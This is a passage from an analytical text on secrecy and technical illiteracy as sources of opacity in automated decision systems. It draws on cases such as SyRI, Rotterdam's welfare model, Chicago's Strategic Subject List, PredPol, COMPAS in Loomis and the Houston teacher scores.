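Secrecy can also make data impossible for outsiders to interpret even after it is published. The machine learning group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles released a widely used dataset of 284,807 card payments made by European cardholders over two days in September 2013, including 492 fraudulent ones. The group left the time and amount of each payment unchanged, but said that confidentiality prevented it from providing the other original features. The dataset instead has 28 columns of principal components, labelled V1 to V28.

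A principal component is a weighted sum of the original features. Suppose a bank records how far each payment took place from the cardholder's home and how many payments the card made in the previous hour. (These features are invented, since the real ones are secret.) The bank first rescales both so that they have an average of 0 and the same spread. If the two tend to rise together, the combination that varies most from payment to payment is:

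V1 = 0.71 × (distance) + 0.71 × (recent payments)

The second component captures the variation that is left, in a direction at right angles to the first:

V2 = 0.71 × (distance) − 0.71 × (recent payments)

A payment with a distance of 2 and a recent-payments value of 1 becomes V1 = 2.13 and V2 = 0.71. Anyone who has both formulas can work back to 2 and 1, apart from rounding error. Someone without them can't tell which features were combined to give 2.13, or in what proportions. When there are dozens of original features, each component may combine all of them.

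The transformation keeps much of the pattern that a computer needs. If the publisher keeps all the components, any two payments are exactly as similar afterwards as they were before, so researchers can still use the data to compare ways of detecting fraud. But a researcher could find a rule as simple as "payments with a very low V14 are usually fraudulent" and still not know what it means. V14 might reflect how quickly the card was used again or where the customer lives, and a regulator would want to know if it was where the customer lives.

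To the researcher, this looks like Burrell's third form of opacity, because an expert has the whole calculation but can't connect it with any human concept. But the cause is secrecy, and the publishers could remove much of the difficulty by releasing the formulas and feature names. They cited confidentiality, which may refer to protecting cardholders' privacy as much as to preventing gaming, so the dataset is not evidence of how much secrecy hinders thieves.

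### SyRI in court

SyRI, the system the Dutch ministry had refused to explain, combined records from public bodies to find people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. Civil rights groups sued the state over the law that authorised it. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court listed 17 categories of permitted data, including tax, housing and work records, and said it was hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

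The state described the method only in outline. Each risk indicator was worth points, with rarer indicators worth more, and anyone whose total passed a cut-off became a potential hit. The claimants believed that SyRI used deep learning, a technique that trains models with many layers of weights, but the state said that it used a simple decision tree, a fixed series of questions. The court found that it could not check the state's account, because the state had withheld the model and the indicators, arguing that citizens could adjust their conduct, and had provided nothing else the judges could verify. An operator can show protected material to a court without publishing it, as the European court later required in the Austrian credit case.

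On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was an important enough aim, but ruled against the law because nobody could verify whether the indicators were valid or whether the model discriminated, for instance against people with an immigration background. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and a risk report could stay in a register for two years without the person knowing. The court also objected to the amount of data used and to the lack of independent review before each project.

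The judgment does not forbid secrecy in fraud detection. The court said that other legal safeguards might make up for the lack of insight into the model. It also refused to order the state to disclose the risk models to the claimants, partly because a separate administrative procedure existed for such requests. The state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

The judgment records the state's fear that people would game the system but gives no example of anyone doing so. Parliamentary papers had already given a few examples of indicators, such as two people registered at different addresses who live together, or a claimant whose savings are known to the tax authority but not to the municipality. The claimant could remove the second discrepancy by declaring the savings, as the law requires, or by hiding them better. Because the full model stayed secret, the case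 can't show which response would have been more common.

### Rotterdam's 315 features

The city of Rotterdam disclosed far more. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud and select, on average, about 1,000 a year for investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of the model in 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that getting the material took nearly two years of requests and negotiation.

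The city handed over the code and the trained model but withheld the training data for privacy reasons. It sent charts of the data instead, and the journalists found that the file behind the charts contained the records, without names. The city confirmed that it had released them by accident.

The model had 315 features, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It used them in 500 decision trees, built one after another so that each corrected errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data and gave a value depending on the results. The model added up these values and converted the total to a score between 0 and 1.

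Because the journalists had the model, they could change one fact and leave everything else the same. They made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged as high risk. When they changed all the features that measured Dutch language skills, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

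The journalists could also use this method to show that a suspicious difference had another cause. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists changed only whether a person had a child, the factor for parents with one child was 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other features that tend to go with being a parent. An outsider who knew only whom the city had investigated could not easily have separated the effect of those features from the effect of having a child.

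The disclosure also revealed problems that the city had little reason to make public. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent better than random selection at finding fraud. Age affected the score most, but people under 27 made up only about 0.4 per cent of the training data (52 people), compared with almost 7 per cent of recipients. Many people had the language code "0", which raised their chance of being flagged, and the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant. The city had also written a test for bias against particular groups but never used it.

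The journalists did not learn which people in the data had committed fraud, so they could show whom the model treated as suspicious, but not whether it made more mistakes about women than men. The city accepted their overall findings and said it had stopped using the model after its own tests found bias it could not remove. Government-backed auditors had also found that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them, according to the version of the investigation carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

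Braun and colleagues report no case of a claimant gaming the model. This is weak evidence that disclosure is safe, because Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021 and handed over the file later, so nobody could have used the file to lower a live score. The features are better evidence that the model was hard to game. A claimant can't change her age or write the caseworker's comments about her. She could lower her score by passing a Dutch test, but that takes months of study and has little to do with whether she reports her income honestly. Many of these features were poor proxies for fraud and hard to fake, so fear of gaming would have been a bad reason to hide them.

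### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a model that it could defend in public. Its Smart Check system selected new welfare applications for further investigation. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked for documents about the system in early 2023 and were surprised when the city complied immediately. The city could not legally share the applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, though they found no sign that the city had altered them.

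The model used 15 features, none of which directly stated gender or ethnic background. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets a reader see how much each feature adds to the score. This made the model much easier to inspect than Rotterdam's. The city tested it on past applications before using it, and sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

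In the first tests, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly selected as those with a Western one. The city retrained the model after changing how much particular past cases counted. For example, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had needed investigation and more to those whose files had not. In a repeat of the test, most of the difference disappeared.

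The city then piloted the retrained model on real applications in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias came back in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22 per cent more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations without becoming much better at finding applications that needed one. In late November, the city announced that it would shelve the project. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, treat the pilot as a failure. The city gives a more favourable account on the platform openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

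Neither account mentions gaming by applicants. The pilot lasted only a few months, and measuring gaming was not a stated goal, so some may have gone unnoticed. But gaming probably does not explain the poor results Lighthouse Reports describes. If applicants had learned to get past the model, it should have missed more of the applications that needed investigation. Instead, its errors shifted mainly towards flagging people who had done nothing wrong. The journalists attribute this to a threshold that was probably too low. Openness let outsiders see these errors, but it could not make the model accurate or fair.

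## Secrecy in policing and criminal courts

A police force has more ways than a bank to keep a system secret. The company that built the system may claim it as a trade secret, as credit bureaus do. The force may refuse to release records under the police exemptions in freedom of information laws. It can also say nothing about the system, because a person whom officers stop more often than her neighbours, unlike a rejected loan applicant, receives no letter that she could ask about.

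Police use predictions to decide where to patrol and whom to watch, and many of the people affected never appear before a judge who could order disclosure. Defendants awaiting sentencing have a lawyer, a hearing and a right to respond to the material before the judge, so secrecy should be harder to maintain in court, but vendors have maintained it there too.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

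In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began using the Strategic Subject List, which scored people by how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores from records without names, and the police then matched each score to a person. The main official account of the list is the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

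After gunfire hit 64 people in Chicago over the Memorial Day weekend of 2016, the police said that 50 of the victims were on the list, according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *Proprietary Algorithms Are Being Used To Enhance Criminal Sentences* (2016). The strength of this evidence depends on how many people were on the list. Later versions scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, and by July 2018 that came to 399,412 people. If the police used the same rule in 2016, the figure shows only that most of the victims had been arrested recently. To test the model, we would need to know how many of the 50 had high scores, and how many people with equally high scores came to no harm.

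Several senior officers told the inspectors that the scores were used only to choose people for the Custom Notification Program, which connects people at risk with social services. But the department's orders also allowed their use in a programme for prosecuting repeat offenders more severely and in a strategy against gangs. The notifications could also harm the people who received them, who might face harsher charges if arrested again. The list also missed some of the people it was supposed to protect. Someone who had survived a shooting but had never been arrested got no score, because the police had no identification number for victims.

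In 2017 the city published the scores without names, along with some of the facts behind them, and outsiders began to work out the formula. Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur, writing in The New York Times, found that age counted most and that gang membership hardly counted. The inspectors later listed the inputs. The fifth version used eight:

- age at the latest arrest
- times shot
- times a victim of aggravated assault or battery
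- arrests for violence
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- arrests for drugs
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

In January 2019, the police launched the sixth version under a new name and dropped gang affiliation and drug arrests as inputs. Anyone can understand these inputs, so the list was hard to understand mainly because the police hadn't said which inputs it used.

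Many police officers didn't know either. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were gang members, but the department's records identified 16.3 per cent as confirmed members. Senior technical staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had the scores, but the county sheriff had been receiving them under a 2015 agreement, and the police sometimes sent them to prosecutors and the mayor's office. When the police decided to end the programme in August 2019, they still had not received the model itself from the university, so they could not have fully explained a score to anyone.

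The data also contained mistakes that the people scored could have spotted. Some records had no age at latest arrest, although younger people got higher scores. Others listed crimes after the person's death, or more weapons incidents in four years than in ten. The inspectors found that such errors affected a small percentage of people. A more common problem was that the scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person's score did not fall if they stayed out of trouble. The model also counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction. All police staff could look up the scores on an internal dashboard, but people whose acquittals the model ignored could not.

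The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the first version, which covered 426 people. It found that the people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One possible reason is that officers used the list to look for suspects. MeriTalk reported that the evaluation cast doubt on whether the list helped reduce violence. The police replied that they had already moved on to the fifth version. According to the inspectors, nobody evaluated versions two to five, so outsiders had evidence only about a model that the police had stopped using.

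The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after spending years and 3.8 million dollars in federal grants on it. The Chicago Sun-Times reported in *CPD decommissions ‘Strategic Subject List’* (2020) that they did so "quietly". A spokesman told the Daily Herald that the decision followed a further review by RAND.

### PredPol's published method and hidden results

PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, predicted where crime would happen rather than who would commit it. Its founders published the basic method in academic papers. In a version from 2015, each small area of a city has a base rate of crime, and every recent crime there raises the expected rate for a while:

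expected rate = base rate + the sum, over past crimes, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. In an invented example, an area has a base rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.018 and one 20 days ago adds 0.003, so the expected rate is about 0.031 a day, or about three times the base rate. The software ranks the areas by expected rate and marks the highest ones as boxes on a map for officers to visit.

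A statistician could explain this formula to a city council in an afternoon, but a resident who understood it still couldn't find out whether her street was in a box, whether officers had gone there because of a prediction, or whether the predictions came true. Reporters obtained the predictions only because someone had left them on an unprotected server linked from a Los Angeles police web page. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the predictions they found there in 2021 covered 38 jurisdictions and disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

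To check the predictions' accuracy, the reporters also needed to know which boxes officers had visited. The company said patrols deter crime, so if no crime occurred in a visited box, either the prediction could have been wrong or the patrol could have worked. Most of the departments said they didn't have these records or that the records weren't public. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough records to test the predictions.

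The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers the 23,760 predictions the software made for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018, about 80 a day. The reporters removed the 129 that coincided with a patrol and compared the rest with crimes reported to the police. They counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the predicted box during the predicted shift, and they enlarged the boxes slightly to allow for errors in the addresses.

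| Type of crime | Predictions without a patrol | Correct | Reported crimes | Crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 |

The success rate of less than half a per cent makes the software look worse than it was, because it made far too many predictions for a small city. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types, so even if each had matched exactly one prediction, the rate would have been about 1.4 per cent. The share of crimes the software predicted is more informative, but it was still poor, at 34 out of 336, or 10 per cent. The Markup judged the predictions slightly better than throwing darts blindly at a map, and noted that officers already know where crime tends to cluster.

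The test covers only reported crimes in one city. The company had warned another department, in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well where there was little crime. Plainfield's police also said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols, so the result can't show whether patrols would have deterred anyone. It does show why publishing a formula is not enough. The company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who praised the software for predicting a robbery to within ten feet, and outsiders couldn't check how typical that was until the reporters obtained the records. His former department told the reporters it wasn't familiar with the incident.

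The other 37 departments could not point to any arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. Geolitica did not answer the reporters' questions, and The Markup reported that the company would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the code for predicting crime.

### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

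The leading case on secret scores in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation staff manage offenders. COMPAS rated three kinds of risk from one to ten, including violent reoffending, and Loomis scored as high risk on all three.

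The sentencing judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal how COMPAS weighed the factors. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how it was calculated.

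The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis on 13 July 2016. It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, could dispute the score with other evidence, and could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, such as how many times the police had arrested him. But like someone who obtains her data from a credit bureau, he could correct a wrong entry but could not tell whether the formula gave a correct one too much weight.

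The court itself lacked information about COMPAS. Loomis objected to the use of his sex in the score, and he and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used it. He said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The judges did not settle this question, but they still held that using sex was acceptable because it made the score more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The other judges had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool.

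The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They must not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports with a COMPAS score must also carry warnings, including that the company has kept the weighting secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

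These limits are hard to enforce. The sentencing judge had cited the score when he refused probation, but he later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Any judge can say the same, and an appeal court can't easily test it. A judge who is warned that the weights are secret still doesn't know how far to discount the score. The defendant in *Loomis* knew that the state had used a score and had a lawyer to contest it, but still could not find out how it worked.

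### Mistakes that secrecy hides

A defendant can be harmed by errors even if he can check his answers, contrary to what the ruling assumed. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole in New York after an incorrect entry on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake only afterwards, and he could not get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. To show that, he would have needed either the formula or a chance to run the form again with the right answer.

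The frequency of such errors is hard to estimate. The COMPAS questionnaire collects 137 items, so an error rate of 1 per cent would put at least one mistake on about three quarters of forms, if errors were independent. The three researchers overestimate the problem when they warn that this rate could put several mistakes on almost every form. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, also objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26. But even with 26 items, a 1 per cent error rate would mean that nearly a quarter of these scores were based on at least one wrong answer.

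The researchers also looked for errors in what Northpointe had published about the formula. Its guide for practitioners gives an equation in which each year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. If that were right, the lowest possible score at each age, which belongs to people with no criminal record and the least risky answers, would fall in a straight line as age increased. In data from Broward County, Florida, the researchers found that the lowest scores formed a bent line instead. Each extra year lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, but by only about 0.021 after 50.

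This reconstruction assumes that the data contain such low-risk people at most ages, which the researchers could only partly check. If it is right, it affects the dispute over ProPublica's 2016 report that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. One of ProPublica's analyses assumed that age had a straight-line effect, which Rudin and colleagues argue made race look more important than it was. Their finding suggests that a misleading description led outside researchers to make a mistake. It doesn't prove that the score is fair, and ProPublica had also found that Black defendants were more often wrongly rated as high risk.

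Northpointe answered that the equation was an informal description for practitioners. It also pointed out that Rudin and colleagues had counted criminal charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the link between criminal history and the score became somewhat clearer, which weakens their earlier suggestion that criminal history counted for little. Critics of a secret model will make mistakes like this one because they have to guess how it works.

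The company also claimed that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring. The researchers replied that the person being scored does not. The judges in Wisconsin evidently lacked that access too. If COMPAS is a regression on a few transformed inputs, as Northpointe's reply suggests, a specialist could follow it easily. Like SCHUFA's old score, it was opaque because it was secret. Rudin also argues more generally for models simple enough to follow, but the errors described here would justify opening COMPAS to defendants even if no simpler model existed.

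### Wexler's argument against a trade secret privilege

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in her 2018 article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. A privilege is a rule that lets someone withhold evidence that a court could otherwise demand. In 2015, for example, a California appeals court allowed the maker of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures, to withhold its source code from a man accused of murder.

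Wexler points out that the privilege developed mainly in civil cases, where a company may sue a competitor partly to learn its secrets. A criminal defendant is rarely a competitor. Courts already refuse requests for irrelevant material, and they can protect relevant material with an order that lets the defence's lawyers and experts examine it for the case but forbids any other use. The privilege therefore matters mostly when the evidence is relevant and a protective order could have covered it. It also tends to make the defendant prove that he needs the information before he has seen it, which Rodríguez could not do.

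Companies argue that protective orders can fail. An expert who has studied a program cannot forget it, and may later work for a rival. This is a real risk, but courts accept it in commercial lawsuits, where the expert is more likely to have ties to a competitor. It would be odd to give a defendant facing prison less access than a company suing over money.

Independent testing is often the better way to measure a program's accuracy, and some argue that it makes access to the code unnecessary. A lab that runs a DNA program on samples of known origin learns how often the program goes wrong, which reading the code might never reveal. But a low average error rate doesn't show that the program was right about a particular defendant, and the rate may not hold for people unlike those tested. When the Wisconsin court approved COMPAS, the state had not yet completed a study of how well the program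 predicted reoffending in Wisconsin.

The kind of access should depend on the suspected error. Rodríguez could have learned what he needed from a second run with one answer corrected, and Northpointe could have arranged that without revealing its formula. A defendant who suspects a fault in the program itself needs access to its code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defendant's experts be allowed to examine TrueAllele's code under a protective order, which is close to what Wexler recommends. Neither remedy helps a person who doesn't know that the police used a program.

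### The European ban and the British disputes

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. It also generally does not cover predictions about places, so a product like PredPol's could remain legal.

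Chicago's list would be a harder case. A police force might say that arrests and shootings are objective facts and that officers made the final decisions. But an arrest doesn't establish that someone committed a crime, and the list scored people the police did not suspect of any particular offence. The word "solely" will matter a great deal, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officers assessed the facts themselves or just followed the score.

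Systems that the ban does not cover can still count as high-risk under the Act, and the separate rules for high-risk systems apply later. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) quotes Article 86, which entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part such a system played in a decision that seriously affects them. National or EU law can restrict this right. The Act also puts police systems in a part of the EU's register that the public cannot see, so a person with a right to an explanation may not know that a system was used.

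Campaigners in Britain have had to spend much of their effort finding out which systems exist. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that almost three quarters of British police forces had used some form of crime prediction, mostly about places but in some forces about individuals. It called for a ban. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents, obtained through freedom of information requests, about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the "homicide prediction project". The ministry said the work was only research and used data on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch said the data also covered people without convictions, including victims. The public had no independent account of what data the project used.

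### Police reports drafted by AI

Police have also begun to use AI to write reports. Draft One, made by the body camera company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft that the officer edits and signs. A prosecutor may rely on the report when deciding whether to charge someone, and the defence may use it to question the officer at trial. If the report contains a false statement, it matters whether the officer wrote it or failed to remove it after the software generated it. Axon designed the product not to keep the original draft, which made it difficult to establish where the statement came from.

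In 2025, Utah and California passed laws on police reports written with generative AI. Utah requires these reports to include a notice that AI was used, and the officer to certify that he or she has checked the report. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a notice and the officer's signature. It also requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on. Neither law requires the vendor to reveal how its model works, but a defence lawyer in California can compare the draft with the recording and the signed report, and ask the officer about a sentence that has no basis in what anyone said.

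## Lack of technical skill among those who must judge the system

Burrell's second form of opacity is technical illiteracy. If a court gave a defence lawyer the source code of a DNA program, she would need an expert to make sense of it, whereas she can compare an AI draft with an officer's recording just by reading and listening.

The technical skill Burrell chiefly meant was the ability to read and write code, which few people learn. But the code is often the least informative part of a machine learning system. The program that trained the invented loan model might be thirty lines long, and nearly the same program could train a spam filter. The applicant's result depended on the weights, the old loans and the threshold. Judging those requires some statistics, such as knowing what an error rate means or whether 52 young people are enough to learn from.

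The people judging a system also need to know where its data came from. Rotterdam's staff could not say what the language code "0" meant. Finally, an institution needs the capacity to check what it buys, which takes staff, money and a contract that allows testing. "Illiteracy" is a loose term for lacking these last two, since neither is learned in a classroom. But without them, an institution may be unable to judge even a system in its own offices.

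### A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time

A true figure can mislead someone who doesn't know what to compare it with. Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 card payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 900 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
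| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The detector is right about 989,910 payments, or 99 per cent. But only 900 of the 10,890 payments it flags are fraudulent, or about 8 per cent. An employee who has heard that the system is 99 per cent accurate may treat a customer with a flagged payment as almost certainly a thief, when the odds are about eleven to one that the payment was legitimate.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent. Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are frauds. If one payment in ten were fraudulent, the same detector would be right about 91 per cent of the payments it flagged. In the original example, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, making it more accurate than the detector even though it caught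 no fraud.

Whether 8 per cent is good enough depends on what the bank does next. Answering a "Was this you?" text takes an honest customer a few seconds, so the bank can reasonably send eleven unnecessary ones for each fraud it stops. Closing the customer's account on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

Published accuracy figures can also mislead readers about how many people are affected by errors. Thalamus, an American company whose Cortex software displays medical graduates' applications to hospitals choosing trainees, says it raised the accuracy of the grades Cortex extracts to over 99.3 per cent after complaints about wrong ones. It checked them against about 20,000 grades. The figure counts grades, and each applicant has several. If each had seven and errors were random, up to 5 per cent of applicants would have at least one wrong grade. Errors may well cluster instead,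 for example in transcripts from a school with an unusual layout. Fewer applicants would then be affected, but some would have several wrong grades.

### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the calculation. SAS compared the growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which indicates how much the difference could be due to chance. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

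A teacher needed some statistics to see what was wrong with that cut-off. The teachers' expert pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 fall into different categories, although the difference between them is not meaningful. The district treated teachers at the bottom as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of them. In practice, between 20 and 25 per cent of these teachers left in each of three school years.

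Secrecy was the teachers' main obstacle, and statistical training would not have let a teacher check her own score. She got a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to her, but SAS kept its algorithms secret even from the district. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, and he still failed to reproduce the scores.

The district is a better example of missing skill. It neither checked the scores it received from SAS nor hired anyone else to check them. It also told teachers that it could not correct one teacher's score alone, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole district, and the new run might change everyone else's results. A district with a statistician and a contract that allowed audits could have tested the scores without publishing any of SAS's secrets.

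The judge, Stephen Smith, did not have to understand the algorithm to reach his decision. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed when they sought independent tests, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals because the controllers could not check the only meaningful evidence against them. Smith held that the teachers were in the same position. The Wisconsin judges in the *Loomis* case, by contrast, approved the use of COMPAS even though one of them complained that the court did not understand it.

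A judge without technical training can usefully ask whether anyone can check a result, but the answer doesn't show whether the result is right. Smith rejected the teachers' claim that using the scores was irrational. He reasoned that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. He also rejected their claim that the system was too vague, because the district had told teachers they could lose their jobs over a low score, and a rule isn't vague just because it may be unfair or prone to error. Smith allowed only the claim about fair procedure to continue, and the parties settled before trial. According to Education Week (2017), the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers because of "unverifiable" scores.

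### Officials who buy systems

Like Houston, many public agencies knew little about the systems they relied on. The legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 public records requests to agencies in 23 American states for *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They asked about six kinds of predictive program, including tools for policing, bail and child protection. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about how its developers had built it.

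Suppliers' confidentiality claims explain some of these failures, but Brauneis and Goodman also found that governments often didn't have the records, either because nobody had created them or because a contractor had kept them. An agency with no record of how a program was built or tested could not explain the program to its own staff or to residents, and probably could not judge it either. Forty-two requests are too few to estimate how common this is, and an agency can understand a system better than its answer to a records request suggests.

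Elected officials depend on government agencies for information. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication on city government, reports that even city council members have struggled to understand how their own police precincts make staffing decisions. Teaching council members to code would do little to solve this because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* notes, agencies often buy automated systems in secret or with limited public oversight.

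### Front-line staff and specialists

Some evidence from medicine suggests that even people who use a system's output every day do not reliably notice when it goes wrong. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by the physician Brian Hudes, describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians received written cases from neurological intensive care together with advice from an AI system. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they did not. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation.

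The last figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a physician who rejected the advice as an ordinary mistake protected the patient just as well as one who suspected manipulation, and physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions. The 49.4 per cent is more worrying, because the questions were medical, and physicians did not need to know anything about code to see that the advice was bad. These were written cases, however, and on a real ward colleagues or test results might catch some of the errors.

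Specialists in machine learning make mistakes too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists' use of two tools that chart how each feature affects a model's output. One of the tools builds the kind of model that Amsterdam later chose for Smart Check. They watched 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. They had planted faults in the data. For instance, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, the average, so the chart showed predicted income jumping at that age. One participant didn't know why 38 should matter so much but accepted it because the chart showed it.

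The participants all worked with code and statistics for a living, yet few could accurately describe what the charts displayed, and many trusted the charts too much. Knowing how the data had been put together, or at least being in the habit of asking, would have helped with the false ages. If a data scientist can miss such an error with a chart designed to help her, a city official who gets the same chart from a supplier is unlikely to do better.

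### Education, and who should bear the burden

Education is the obvious remedy for a lack of skill, and some of it takes little effort. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) gave physicians problems much like the fraud example and asked how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The physicians got 10 per cent of the answers right when the problems used percentages, and 46 per cent right when the problems gave the same information as counts of people. More than half the answers were still wrong, but the improvement came from changing the wording, and whoever publishes the figure can make that change for every reader at once.

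Programming takes much longer to learn, and the Houston teachers would have had no code to read once they had learned it. A borrower who was refused a loan and did get the code would still have to study for months to contest one decision.

The main objection to education as a remedy is that it makes the affected person responsible for a difficulty the operator created. A lender can spread the work of producing a clear explanation across thousands of decisions made with the same model, while an applicant would have to do all the work of learning to understand her own. The Court of Justice of the European Union took much the same view in the Austrian credit case, when it held that a bureau can't meet its duty by sending a complex formula.

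The objection is convincing for individual decisions, but it doesn't apply to everyone who must judge a system. Voters and jurors sometimes have to judge whether a public body should use a score at all, and an operator's explanation is a poor substitute for their own understanding because the operator has a stake in the answer. It is also fair to expect training of officials who buy systems and staff who act on the results, because judging those systems is part of their job. Employers don't reliably provide this training. *US Medical Residencies Are Flying Blind on AI Training, National Survey* (2026) reports that formal teaching about AI varies widely between American training programmes in internal medicine, although the trainees already use generative AI tools informally. The respondents were programme directors, so the survey doesn't measure what the trainees know.

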